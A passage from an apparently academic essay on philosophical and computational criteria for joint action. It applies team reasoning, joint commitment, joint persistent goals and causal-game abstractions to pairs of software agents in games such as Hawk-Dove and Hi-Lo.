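| **Premise 4** | I want outcome 1 more than outcome 2. | It is common knowledge in S that A gives a higher U than any other combination. |
| **Conclusion** | I should choose left. | I should do my part of A. |

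Identifying with a group means thinking of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. The individual schema has no premise about group identification because the reasoner takes for granted that the agent is "I". If the group S has only one member, the team schema becomes individual reasoning.

Premises 2 and 3 cause the problem in Hi-Lo because an agent can't predict the result of playing high without predicting what the other agent will do. Under the team schema, each agent ranks whole combinations of actions, so it needs no separate prediction. The combination in which both play high gives the highest U, so each agent concludes that it should play high.

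The two schemas can conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player should exploit the other under individual reasoning but cooperate under team reasoning. Gold and Sugden reply that nobody can consistently use both schemas at once, because one treats "me" as the agent and the other treats "us" as the agent.

Giving two agents the same objective doesn't make them team reasoners. Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 8, mutual defection pays each 6, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 0. If each player cares only about the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 8 to both, mutual defection 6, and a mismatch 5. The players then have the same preferences, but they are in a version of Hi-Lo, and each still has to guess what the other will do. Two software agents rewarded for their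 average result could be in the same position.

### Hawk-Dove under each schema

In hawk-dove, each agent predicts the other's choice and picks its own best response. This reasoning follows the individual schema, so on Gold and Sugden's account neither agent has a collective intention, whatever each believes about the other.

The team schema needs a value of U for each outcome. Many papers on team reasoning use the average of the members' payoffs, as Gold notes. Sharing (dove-dove) then scores 2, either one-sided outcome scores 1.5, and a fight scores −5. Dove-dove is the best combination, so each agent concludes it should play dove. Two team reasoners with this objective would never produce hawk-dove.

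A team with a different objective might choose hawk-dove. For example, if agent 1's payoff counts more than twice as much as agent 2's, perhaps because agent 1's job is urgent, then hawk-dove gives the highest U. Sugden's later work would rule this out, because he treats team reasoning as cooperation for mutual benefit, which requires each member to get more than it could guarantee itself. Agent 2 gets only 0 in hawk-dove, which it can guarantee itself by playing dove. Almost any pattern of choices is best for some imaginable team, so an evaluator has to establish the team's objective independently of the choices it is supposed to explain.

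Sharing doesn't prove team reasoning either. An agent that cared about the average payoff but reasoned on its own would also play dove here, whatever it expected the other agent to do.

### The same choices for different reasons

Gold and Sugden use two versions of Hi-Lo to show that different reasoning can produce the same behaviour. In the first, each player thinks the other is equally likely to play high or low, so both play high because its expected payoff is 1, compared with 1/2 for low. In the second, it is common knowledge that each player identifies with the pair and sees that both playing high is best for it, and each plays high as their part of that combination. The players' intentions are collective only in the second version, because only there do they reason as a pair.

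If Gold and Sugden are right, a log of choices in Hi-Lo can't establish joint action, however long it is. A pair that uses team reasoning and a pair whose members each best-respond to the other can both play high in every round and earn the same payoffs.

### When the other may not think as "we"

The team schema assumes common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group. Strangers rarely have this common knowledge, and two programs from different developers may not either. Bacharach's theory allows for doubt about whether others identify with the group. He held that whether someone sees a problem as "ours" depends on their frame, the set of concepts they use to think about the situation. He thought people don't choose their frame, and compared framing to the way some people see a duck and others a rabbit in the same drawing.

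Bacharach suggested that a game encourages the "we" frame when it has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome the players could reach. Hi-Lo normally has this effect, but the prisoner's dilemma has it less reliably, because a player may instead notice that the other could double-cross her. Hawk-Dove has such an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, where each agent gets 5/3 when sharing would give 2. The game also offers an obvious chance to double-cross a partner who shares. So on Bacharach's account, we should expect only some players to see Hawk-Dove as a shared problem.

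Let ω be the probability that any given player thinks as "we". In what Bacharach called circumspect team reasoning, a player who does so asks which plan would be best for the group if only the players who think as "we" follow it. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 again, and assume that everyone else defects. If the plan is for both to cooperate:

- both do so with probability ω², for an average payoff of 8,
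- exactly one does so with probability 2ω(1 − ω), for an average of 5, and
- neither does so with probability (1 − ω)², for an average of 6.

The plan is therefore worth 4ω² − 2ω + 6. A plan to defect is worth 6 for certain, so cooperating is better only if ω is above 1/2. (A plan for just one of them to cooperate is worth 6 − ω, which is always worse than defecting.) An agent that defects may be a team reasoner that thinks too few others are team reasoners. According to Gold and Sugden, Bacharach used the theory to explain why some people cooperate in this game and others defect. When people play it once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50% cooperate.

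The same reasoning has an odd result in Hawk-Dove. Assume that agents who don't think as "we" play hawk. Playing dove instead of hawk raises the pair's average payoff from 1.5 to 2 against a dove, and from −5 to 1.5 against a hawk. A circumspect team reasoner therefore plays dove whatever the value of ω, even when it is nearly sure that the other agent will play hawk. If it meets an ordinary optimiser, the outcome is hawk-dove, and the team reasoner gets 0 while the optimiser gets 3. An observer would see the same outcome if both agents were playing best responses.

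### Sugden on assurance

It is unclear whether the agent that yields in that case is part of a team. Gold and Sugden point out that a player who uses circumspect reasoning can conclude that he should cooperate even when he is almost certain that the other is free riding. Sugden's own version avoids this by requiring assurance, so that each member does its part on the understanding that the others will do theirs.

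Sugden compares a commitment to team reasoning to a treaty that countries ratify separately, but that none has to act on until enough of them have ratified it. Similarly, an agent can commit itself to team reasoning in advance, but it acts on that commitment only if it has reason to believe that the others have made it too. Public promises or experience can supply that reason. For example, someone who has often seen strangers give each other directions has grounds to think that they accept the practice. Sugden doesn't claim that team reasoning is valid, only that many people endorse it.

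The two versions lead to different behaviour when a partner doesn't do its part. Bacharach's team reasoner adopts the group's goal and pursues it even if others don't, whereas Sugden's is ready to do its part but needn't pursue the goal alone. Suppose one of the computing agents shares the block until the other takes all of it, and then stops sharing. It could be a team reasoner of Sugden's kind that is no longer assured the other will do its part, or a self-interested agent carrying out the threat that had sustained the sharing.

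### Roth's objection

Roth (2014), in *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention*, asks what a participant must believe about the others before it can form an intention. Intending to do something means settling that one will do it. Team reasoning seems to meet this condition because each agent intends only its own part, and an agent in Hi-Lo can play high whatever the other does. But in many joint actions, a person can't do their part alone, such as dancing half of a tango or lifting one end of a sofa that is too heavy for one person to budge. In others, a person could act alone but would have no reason to, like someone who plans to leave town in order to elope. Participants in both kinds of activity need some reason to think the others will join in.

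Roth considers two ways to provide it. Each agent could intend to play high if the other does. But each presumably also intends to play low if the other does, so this only restates the problem. Alternatively, each could have evidence that the other will play high, or that the other is a team reasoner and will therefore play high. But an agent with that evidence no longer needs team reasoning, because playing high is now its individual best response. Roth concludes that if team reasoning is a distinct and rational way to think, a team reasoner must be entitled to presume, without evidence, that the others reason the same way. The entitlement lapses if there is good evidence that they won't cooperate.

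This is a problem for Sugden, whose assurance can come from experience, although he isn't trying to prove that team reasoning is rational. It is less of a problem for team reasoning as a test for joint action. Evidence makes team reasoning redundant in Hi-Lo because the best combination there is also an equilibrium, which isn't true in Hawk-Dove. An individual reasoner that learns its partner will play dove has a reason to play hawk, while a team reasoner with the averaging objective still plays dove. Even in Hi-Lo, an agent that could have reached its choice by individual reasoning may have reached it by team reasoning, and the criterion depends on which it used. In practice, though, agents with a long history together have plenty of evidence about each other, so it is hard to infer how they reason from their success at coordinating.

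Roth also reports an example from Bratman that suggests team reasoning isn't necessary for joint action. Two weak-willed lovers conclude through team reasoning that it would be best for them not to elope, but they elope together anyway, each intending to play a part in it. An evaluator who finds no team reasoning behind an action therefore can't conclude that the agents acted separately.

### Pacherie's lighter version and Blomberg's objection

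The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie recommends team reasoning because it demands less of the participants. Bratman's account requires each participant to have intentions about the other's intentions, but young children seem to act together before they can think about intentions in this way. In Pacherie's version, two agents share an intention if each thinks of itself as a member of the team, reasons about what the team should do, and therefore intends to do its part. They don't need to communicate or hold elaborate beliefs about each other's minds, which makes the account easier to apply to simple software agents. But two agents could then meet the conditions without either knowing that the other does, and Sugden would say that they lack assurance.

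Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, argues that seeing oneself and others as parts of one agent doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the parts of an agent can coerce each other. A company may act as a single agent while its security guards and locked doors make some employees comply, and a dictator may let his officials fight to the death over state policy. In each case the whole can pursue its goal as long as the parts play their roles, willingly or not. People who think of themselves as one agent could likewise force each other to serve its goal. Blomberg instead proposes that participants act as if they were parts of a properly functioning single *body*, which he argues does capture cooperation.

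A computing agent could pass the team-reasoning test and still treat its partner as a component. It might ask how "we" can finish both jobs soonest, decide that the other agent should wait, and suspend the other agent's job by force. Blomberg's objection concerns *cooperative* joint action, and he allows that joint action in a broader sense may be compatible with some force. If two people are cooking together and the oven door breaks, one might shove the other against it to keep the heat in, and both might still be making dinner together. So his objection doesn't rule out using team reasoning to distinguish joint action from equilibrium play, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the agents are cooperating also has to check how each treats the other's choices.

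### Evidence about the unit of agency

Under this criterion, an evaluator needs to know whether each agent took the decision to be its own or the pair's. An individual reasoner predicts what the other agent will do and compares its own options given that prediction. The computing agent that waits might reason that the other will take the block and that a collision would be worse than waiting. A team reasoner compares combinations of both agents' actions by how well they serve the pair, and waits because that is its part in the best combination.

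The word "we" in an agent's output doesn't show that the agent is team reasoning, since it can write "we" while calculating only its own payoff. Team reasoning also doesn't have to appear in words. Some philosophers object that people often form collective intentions without deliberating. Gold answers that team reasoning describes the goal and logic behind a choice, and that people can follow that logic without being aware of it.

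With Gold's answer, the criterion fits more cases but is harder to apply. If an agent needn't spell out its reasoning, the evaluator has to infer it, and in Hi-Lo the agent's choices are the same whether it reasons as "I" or as "we". The evaluator needs evidence of how the agent reached its choice, or choices from other situations in which "What should I do?" and "What should we do?" have different answers. Knowing that the agents are good at pursuing goals doesn't help. Neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks an agent can use goal-directed reasoning to decide whether to think as "I" or as "we", because every goal already belongs to an "I" or a "we".

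The evidence also has to cover both agents. In the Hawk-Dove case where a team reasoner yields to an ordinary optimiser, an evaluator who examined only the agent that yielded would find real team reasoning and could wrongly report that the two acted together.

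## Commitment as a criterion

A team reasoner that yields to an ordinary optimiser gets 0 in Hawk-Dove, but it has no grounds for complaint, because the optimiser never committed to sharing. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert considers such grounds essential to joint action. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together when Jack speeds up so much that Sue can't keep pace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert thinks Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and infers that Jack had an obligation to notice and slow down.

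Gilbert traces the obligation to a joint commitment, which the parties make together. Each must openly express readiness to be committed with the others. The commitment ends only when all of them agree to end it, whereas a personal decision can be dropped by the person who made it. Gilbert treats joint commitment as primitive, so she doesn't build it out of individual intentions and beliefs.

Jack owes this to Sue in particular. A passer-by might also criticise him, but Jack could tell them to mind their own business. Roth (2004) argues in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* that Sue's criticism, unlike the passer-by's, is part of the walk itself. Sue can also release Jack from the obligation, which the passer-by can't.

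### Surprise and breach in Hawk-Dove

Suppose that for hundreds of rounds agent 1 has claimed the resource and agent 2 has yielded. Then agent 2 claims it too, and both get −5. Agent 1 had good reason to expect its usual 3, but agent 2 broke no obligation, because it had never given agent 1 a right to the resource. Bratman also distinguishes disappointing someone's expectation from violating their entitlement.

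Now suppose the agents had agreed that agent 1 would claim in odd rounds and agent 2 in even ones. If agent 2 claims in round 7, the payoffs are again −5 each, but this time agent 1 has grounds to object, and agent 2 should have asked first.

Gilbert's account therefore doesn't count hawk-dove as joint action if neither agent has expressed readiness to be committed to the other. This holds even when both agents intend the outcome, which was the hardest case for Bratman. Her account does count the mission of Ludwig's saboteurs, who agree on it and then carry it out without contact, because their commitment doesn't depend on staying in touch.

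An evaluator could look for agents that ask to be released from an agreement, offer excuses for breaking it, or cite it when they object. Punishment alone is weak evidence of commitment, since a self-interested agent in a repeated game also punishes a partner that stops sharing. Such an agent may also accept an excuse that shows the lapse won't recur. It is stronger evidence if an agent asks its partner's permission to depart from an arrangement even though the partner could neither detect nor punish the departure.

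### Acting together without obligations

Bratman doubts that joint action always involves obligations of this kind. He imagines two Ayn Rand fans who sing together after telling each other "no obligations", and two people who meet by accident and walk together very briefly. In other cases, one participant coerces the other, or the partners are engaged in ethnic cleansing. Bratman thinks that in some versions of each case, people act together without owing each other their continued participation. If a master insists that a slave needs his permission to stop, Bratman regards the claim as bluff.

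Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he explains these through ordinary morality, since such people often make promises or deliberately lead each other to rely on them. Roth replies that this leaves some cases out. People who know each other well may already expect each other to do their parts, without anyone having set out to create the expectation, and they still seem to have commitments to each other.

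According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert replies to Bratman that the obligations of joint commitment aren't moral ones. A lazy plunderer can owe his partner more effort in searching for loot, even though it is morally wrong for either of them to plunder. She says that even someone whose partners coerced them into joining has such obligations. This answers the coerced and immoral cases only if obligations can be independent of morality. The encyclopedia entry points out that Gilbert makes this harder to believe when she explains the obligations in terms of ownership, since claims of ownership seem open to moral objections too.

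The singers are a harder case, because they have openly disclaimed what Gilbert says they must have. A defender of her view could say that they have given each other permission in advance to stop, but still owe it to each other not to spoil the song while it lasts. That would keep the obligation but give up the ban on leaving unilaterally. Roth thinks the ban is too strong anyway, and that participants have some discretion to revise or leave a shared activity, though the others can challenge them.

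Critics also say Gilbert's account is circular, because expressing readiness to each other already looks like something people do together. An evaluator faces a practical version of this problem when one software agent proposes a division of labour and the other answers "OK". The answer might express readiness to be bound, or merely confirm that the message arrived.

### A commitment that a program can have

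It is also unclear whether a program can owe anyone anything. Computer scientists have avoided this question by defining commitment as a goal that agents keep until certain conditions hold. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules but aren't a team, with a convoy. Being a team takes the convoy drivers extra effort, but in return each can expect the arrangement to survive certain failures and misunderstandings.

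In *On Acting Together* (1990), Levesque, Cohen and Nunes use a convoy example to criticise Tuomela and Miller's account of we-intentions. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part, and both know this. If A discovers that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, but nothing in their intentions stops him from speeding off without telling B. The mere possibility of leaving without a word also causes trouble, because if B pulls over with a fault in his car, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

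To fix this, Levesque and his co-authors define a *joint persistent goal*. Let p be what the agents are trying to bring about and q their reason for doing so. Two agents have a joint persistent goal if all of the following hold:

- They mutually believe that p is not yet true. (Mutual belief has the same layers as common knowledge, but what the agents believe can be false.)
- They mutually believe that both want p to become true.
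- They mutually believe that each has p as a *weak goal*, and this continues until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

An agent has p as a weak goal if it is in one of three states:

- It doesn't believe that p is true, and wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and wants this to become mutual belief.
- It believes that p will never be true, and wants this to become mutual belief.

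An agent that privately learns that the goal is impossible can stop pursuing it without its partner's permission, but it must then try to tell its partner. The partner can't stop merely because it suspects that the first agent has stopped. It has to keep going until the two agree on the status of the goal. This is reasonable because it can count on being told if its work has become pointless.

Suppose agent 1 is taking a parcel to a depot, where agent 2 will collect it and deliver it to a customer. Here p is "the customer has the parcel" and q is "the customer still wants it". On the way, agent 1 learns that the customer has cancelled. If each agent is trying to maximise its own earnings, agent 1 turns round and looks for other work, leaving agent 2 waiting at the depot. If they are acting as a team, agent 1 still turns round, but it should tell agent 2 about the cancellation and try again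 if it gets no reply. Agent 2 should keep waiting until it hears. Once both know that the order is cancelled, and know that they both know, neither has any further duty.

The 1990 definition doesn't quite produce this result, because its weak goal covers success and impossibility but not the case where the goal has become irrelevant. Read literally, it requires agent 1 to keep the goal of delivering the parcel until the cancellation is mutually believed, but doesn't require it to report the cancellation. One solution is to define p as "the customer has a parcel they still want", which the cancellation makes impossible. Another is to add irrelevance to the list of things an agent must make known. MIT OpenCourseWare's reading notes on *Teamwork* include it.

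The same duty to inform distinguishes partners from optimisers in the computing-time example. Suppose the agent that always takes the block learns that its job is no longer needed. In the one-sided equilibrium, it gains nothing by telling the waiting agent that the block is free. If the two agents had a joint persistent goal of finishing both jobs, it would have to share the news if that goal had become impossible or pointless.

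This kind of commitment is also easier to leave than Gilbert's. The condition q can include an expiry date or an unresolvable disagreement. For Bratman's singers, q could be "we both still feel like singing", so either singer could end the duet by making it clear that they no longer felt like it.

The definition is very strict in another respect. If one agent suspects that the other doesn't share the goal, or even believes that the other has the same suspicion about it, they lack the mutual belief and so have no joint commitment. Many effective partnerships between programs from different developers would fail that test. Levesque and colleagues also acknowledge that their account gives no way to recognise true commitment or avoid deception, so an evaluator would need another way to detect it.

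### When notification is worth its cost

*Towards Flexible Teamwork*, by the computer scientist Milind Tambe, lists failures from simulated military helicopter exercises in 1995 and 1996, when the pilot agents followed coordination plans written for particular situations. One commander ended an engagement and flew home without its company. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, so the company planned a needless detour around it. In a third case, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for its report.

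Tambe responded with STEAM, a general model of teamwork based on joint intentions and implemented in about 300 rules that don't depend on the task. It also takes communication overhead into account. Notification can't be enough, because a wrecked helicopter like the crashed scout can't report that it has failed. Levesque and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that agents can always reach the right mutual belief. To handle them, STEAM's agents also monitor one another's performance and can reassign roles.

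Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, go further and give mutual belief no value in itself. They define a team as agents with the same payoff function and no private goals, and then ask when communication improves the team's result. Suppose sending a message reduces the delivery team's payoff by 2 but prevents a loss of 10 if agent 2 hasn't heard about the cancellation. If there is a 90% chance that agent 2 already knows, the message prevents an expected loss of only 1, so agent 1 should stay silent. Under joint intentions theory, agent 1 would send the message anyway. Pynadath and Tambe also found that STEAM tends to communicate more than it should in a significant range of situations.

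So silence doesn't disprove teamwork when messages take a lot of resources to send or the partner probably knows already. Notification doesn't prove joint commitment either, because two agents rewarded for their combined result will inform each other whenever doing so increases their reward, and Gold and Sugden showed that agents with the same payoff function can still reason separately. Like help, notification is better evidence when the sender gives something up to provide it and the partner can't return the favor.

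### Shared plans and plans that merely fit

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, describe the plan behind a joint action in more detail. In their model, which they call SharedPlans, a group has a collaborative plan only if:

- its members mutually believe in a recipe for the action, meaning a way of doing it, which may still be incomplete,
- each intends that the group's action be done,
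- each intends that the others succeed in their parts, and
- individuals or subgroups have plans for the parts.

In one of their examples, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but she has to avoid planning to use a pan when he needs it, and to tell him if she sees a conflict. For the dessert, both of them must know the details. An evaluator can use this structure to locate the joint action within a larger system. For example, two agents may have a shared plan for a report as a whole, individual plans for separate chapters, and another shared plan for the summary.

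In ordinary hawk-dove, agent 2 doesn't intend that agent 1 succeed in claiming the resource, so the agents have no SharedPlan. But agents can take each other's intentions into account without intending each other's success. Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge give an example in *Intentions in Equilibrium*. Bob decides to watch football at home. His wife, Alice, dislikes football, so she decides to visit friends. She takes his plan into account, but they have no common goal.

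Grant and his co-authors model each agent as having beliefs, desires and a set of intentions. An agent's benefit is how much it values what everyone's intentions would bring about, minus the cost of its own actions. The agents' intentions are *Nash stable* if no agent, judging by its own beliefs, could do better by changing only its own intentions. The paper proves that Nash stable intentions are the Nash equilibria of a game in which agents choose intentions instead of actions.

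The parking example resembles Hawk-Dove. Alice and Bob each value parking at 100. The easy space costs 10 to park in and the hard one costs 25, so they are worth 90 and 75. If Alice and Bob ignore each other, both head for the easy space. Once they take account of each other's intentions, there are two stable outcomes, one where Alice gets the easy space and Bob settles for the hard one, and one where the roles are switched. If Alice's records show that she read Bob's plan and changed hers to fit, that is evidence of coordination but not of commitment, because Bob could change his plan the next day without owing her notice.

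The model also shows why apparent sacrifices can mislead. In another example, Bob is ill and works for Alice, who wants a holiday but needs him in the office. An antibiotic would cure him at a cost of 20. A homeopathic remedy costs 10 and won't work, but Bob believes it will. Given their actual beliefs, Bob takes the remedy and Alice stays at work. If both knew the facts, he would take the antibiotic and she would go away. An observer who assumed that Alice expected Bob to recover might think she had given up her holiday for the business, but she stayed because she didn't expect him to be well. An evaluator has to work out the agent's best response given its beliefs at the time before treating an apparent sacrifice as a sign of commitment.

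### Rules and memory in language-model agents

Developers who connect language-model agents can easily force them to notify each other. If a framework automatically messages every agent whenever one of them marks a task as cancelled, the message is evidence only about the framework, not about the agent that marked the task. Even if the agent sends the message itself, it may be following an instruction to report cancellations.

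On Levesque and colleagues' definition, who wrote an agent's rule for informing its partner matters less than how widely the agent applies it. An agent with a narrow rule sends one message and stops. An agent that has the goal of keeping its partner informed will try another channel if the first fails, and will also pass on news that no rule mentions, such as an email suggesting that the customer has moved abroad. A program that does this reliably behaves as the definition requires, even if a developer designed it to. On Gilbert's account, the origin of the behavior matters more, because the agents must have expressed to each other their readiness to commit jointly. A developer doesn't meet this condition for them by assigning them to the same task.

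Memory raises a different difficulty, because many language-model agents start each session with only the text they are given. Suppose two agents agree on Monday to finish a job, and one starts on Tuesday with no record of the agreement. For Gilbert, forgetting doesn't end a joint commitment, so the other agent could still object, provided that Tuesday's session counts as the same party. A joint persistent goal, however, requires the weak goal to last until the agents mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. If one agent loses the goal before then, the stranger result is that they had no joint persistent goal even on Monday. Levesque and colleagues use the same reasoning to reject an earlier version of their own definition.

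A record outside the agents can carry a commitment from one session to the next. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes a store that keeps each agent's current intentions and checks new ones for conflicts. The store is meant partly to prevent "stale intent", where a system keeps pursuing an objective after, for example, a customer has cancelled the order. In the paper's one demonstration, which uses a simulated plant, a scheduling agent requests a batch run that would draw about 92% of the plant's peak load, while an energy agent requests that the load stay below 80% during the same hours. A language model translates the two requests into a formal structure, and ordinary code detects the conflict and proposes delaying the batch. The system only advises, so an agent can reject the proposal.

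Such a store would help an evaluator see what each agent had declared and when it changed. But two compatible entries may record only separate plans, like Alice's evening out and Bob's football. To record a joint commitment, the store would also need an entry that both agents had accepted, with the common goal, the conditions for dropping it and whom to tell when those conditions are met. Even then, an agent that reads "wait during odd hours" at the start of a session may obey without treating the arrangement as shared, so the evaluator would need to see how it responds when the other agent's job fails.

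## Criteria that read joint action from behaviour

A program's behaviour is usually recorded, but its intentions, reasoning and commitments are hard to observe. Several accounts of joint action don't require shared intentions, and some don't require mental states. These accounts need a stricter criterion than coordination, because two strangers walking side by side, in Bratman's example, coordinate their movements without acting jointly.

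### Collective goals

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, separate two questions that most philosophers answer together: what distinguishes acting jointly from acting in parallel, and which states of the agents cause their actions when they act jointly. An answer to the first question is "mechanistically neutral" if it doesn't commit anyone to an answer to the second. Biologists already work this way with leaf-cutter ants. They discovered that the ants' actions have the goal of feeding and protecting a fungus, mostly without knowing what about the ants gives their actions this goal.

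On Butterfill and Sinigaglia's Collective Goal Account, agents act jointly when their actions have a collective goal, and otherwise they merely act in parallel. "The leaves fell from the tree" is true because each leaf fell, but "the leaves blocked the drain" can be true even if no single leaf blocked it. Similarly, if someone drops one cigarette butt a day into a drain in order to block it, the actions have that goal collectively. Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that an outcome is a collective goal of several agents' actions if some state, structure or situation coordinates all the actions in a way that would normally help to bring the outcome about. An intention, a habit or a scent trail can do this.

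Suppose hunters from two villages, each unaware of the other, shoot the same bear at the same moment. Neither shot would have been fatal alone. Two friends from a city hide in a tree and kill a bear in the same way. In both cases each shot has the goal of killing the bear, but only the friends have that goal collectively, because only they coordinate. (Some of the philosophers who heard the example disagreed about which hunters act jointly, so Butterfill and Sinigaglia put little weight on it.)

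The account probably classes hawk-dove play as joint action. Both agents want to avoid a fight, and neither can avoid it unless the other does, so avoiding it is a single outcome for both. Their settled expectations about each other coordinate their choices and normally prevent fights. Avoiding a fight therefore looks like a collective goal.

A case in *Joint Action* (Butterfill 2016) makes it less promising to object that the expectations only happen to prevent fights, and that the agents don't coordinate *in order to* prevent them. Two strangers on a plane each want to block the aisle. Each sees that the other is unlikely to move, and positions herself so that the two of them fill the gap. Butterfill accepts that blocking the aisle is a collective goal of their actions, but denies that they are acting jointly, because each treats the other as a bulky object that helps fill the gap.

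To exclude the strangers, he suggests requiring intentions that specify the collective goal. The strangers can't rationally intend to block the aisle as a collective goal, since neither believes the other is trying to block it. The requirement would also exclude a computing agent that regards the other as an obstacle, but the evaluator would have to examine the agents' internals again. An account that stays neutral about mechanisms has to count the strangers, and probably hawk-dove, as joint action.

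Butterfill and Sinigaglia don't claim that the account is correct. They allow that it may lack something essential, such as cooperation or commitment. To decide whether it does, they would find out whether the mechanisms that produce collective goals also produce that feature. Doing this for AI agents would take a research programme rather than a test.

### Shared agency without plans

Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* still requires mental states for joint action, but not long-term planning. Bratman's intentions are parts of plans that persist over time, and small children and many animals may have no such plans. Asarnow imagines a series of creatures with increasingly complex minds and asks when they become able to act together.

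Asarnow's simplest creatures have beliefs and desires, but no desires about what others do. Two of them can each believe that both are engaged in some activity, and each can most want to do its own part given that the other is doing the rest. Asarnow models this on Nash equilibrium and calls it "a far cry from shared agency". In the next pair, each creature also wants *both* of them to do the activity, which gives it a motive to help the other.

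More advanced creatures have desires about each other's minds. Each wants the other to be moved by its own desire to take part, which rules out force. Each also wants to respond to what the other does, and wants neither of them to frustrate what the other most desires. But desires change easily, so Asarnow adds volitions, which are decisions to act now or very soon. He argues that if two people who meet by chance and walk a few blocks together are acting together, then two creatures with these desires and volitions can act together too.

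Hawk-dove fails at the second stage. Agent 2 wants to play dove given that agent 1 plays hawk, but it doesn't want agent 1 to play hawk. The account excludes hawk-dove for much the same reason as Bratman's does. It also has a similar drawback, because the evaluator has to establish what each agent wants the other to do. Its conditions, like Bratman's, are only sufficient.

Asarnow's account of joint action does not require plans, which helps with language-model agents that forget everything between sessions. On this account, two such agents can act jointly within a session even if neither can carry a plan into the next one.

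### Joint control

The preprint *Joint Guidance* argues that a shared intention isn't enough for joint action, even when it causes exactly what the participants intended. In its example, two climbers in linked harnesses agree to lean back over a cliff edge on the count of three. At "three" both faint from fear, slump backwards into the right position and descend in perfect synchrony. Their intention caused the descent, but they had no control over it. *Joint Guidance* concludes that something is a joint action only if it comes from a capacity to guide action jointly. This capacity has to be more than each participant controlling their own movements, because people acting separately do that too.

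The preprint identifies two components of this capacity. The first is task co-representation, in which each participant keeps track of the others' tasks as well as their own. In an experiment by Sebanz and colleagues, two people shared a reaction-time task, each responding to a different cue. They were slower when a cue appeared on the side that didn't match the response, an effect also seen in people who do the whole task alone. The preprint takes this as evidence that each person represents the other's part. But co-representation also occurs in competition, so finding it doesn't rule out a competitive interaction such as hawk-dove.

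The control account's second component, a sense of commitment, excludes hawk-dove. It is a psychological drive to keep doing one's part because someone else is relying on it. In hawk-dove, agent 1 relies on agent 2 to yield, but agent 2 yields for its own sake. The account also holds that joint action needs continuous feedback between the participants, which would rule out Ludwig's saboteurs, who avoid all contact during their mission.

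An equilibrium can correct small deviations without joint guidance. In hawk-dove, if agent 1 plays dove once by mistake, the slip barely changes what either agent expects, and both return to the pattern in the next round. Checking only whether agents restore a disturbed pattern, without considering the agents' psychology, would therefore be misleading in this game.

### Causal games and the one-agent model

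Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) argue in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that for a group to be usefully treated as a single agent, a one-agent model must correctly predict the group's behaviour, including after someone intervenes. They set aside what goes on inside the agents.

A causal game describes the group with object variables and mechanism variables. In Hawk-Dove, the object variables are the two agents' choices and their payoffs. Each has a mechanism variable that governs it. The mechanism for a choice is the agent's policy, such as its probability of playing hawk, and the mechanism for a payoff is the rule that assigns a payoff to each pair of choices. The policies depend on each other and on the payoff rules. A *solution* is a setting of all the mechanisms that satisfies these dependencies at once. If both agents play best responses, the solutions are the Nash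 equilibria.

An evaluator can intervene on a mechanism, for example by changing agent 2's payoff rule, and work out the new solutions. Agent 1's best response depends on its own payoffs and agent 2's policy, but not directly on agent 2's payoffs. If those payoffs change but agent 2's policy doesn't, agent 1 has no reason to act differently.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent using a *rationality relation*, which takes a utility function and lists the policies a rational agent might adopt in each possible setting of the other mechanisms. Under best-response rationality, these are the policies with the highest expected utility. A policy variable counts as an agent, relative to that relation and utility function, if its value is on the list in every setting. Some of these settings never occur in practice, so one can't establish from a log that a variable is an agent.

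The definition is very permissive. A timer that makes a program wait in odd hours counts as an agent with constant utility, because every policy is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if changing the other mechanisms can change how it behaves given the same inputs, which is not true of the timer.

Now take a detailed model M with several agents and a simpler model M* with one. The evaluator decides which variables in M correspond to which in M*, and chooses a mapping τ that translates values and a mapping ω that translates interventions. M* is a valid abstraction of M if two procedures give the same result:

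1. Make an intervention y in M, find the solutions, and translate the resulting behaviour with τ.
2. Translate y into ω(y), apply it to M*, and find the solutions there.

In symbols, where V and V* are the object variables of the two models and S gives the solutions after an intervention:

P under S(M; y) of τ(V) = P under S(M*; ω(y)) of V*

Each side is a set of probability distributions, one for each solution. The two sets must match under no intervention and under every intervention that ω covers. The abstraction is *strong* if every setting of the mechanisms in M* also has a counterpart in M.

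Two agents can share an objective and still fail this test. In Hi-Lo, a single agent choosing for both players would always pick high-high, but two agents that each best-respond to the other can also end up at low-low, so the one-agent model isn't valid.

The result changes if each agent reasons as a "first mover", choosing on the assumption that the other will adapt. Both then choose high, and the one-agent model is valid. In Hawk-Dove, the same reasoning would lead both agents to play hawk, each expecting the other to yield, which is the worst outcome for both.

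### An actor and a critic

One-agent models work well for actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions to maximise the predicted reward. Neither tries to maximise the reward itself, but the system as a whole seems to.

Suppose there are two states. The chance of a reward is 0.2 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. An accurate critic predicts:

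- 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 for action 0, and
- 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 for action 1.

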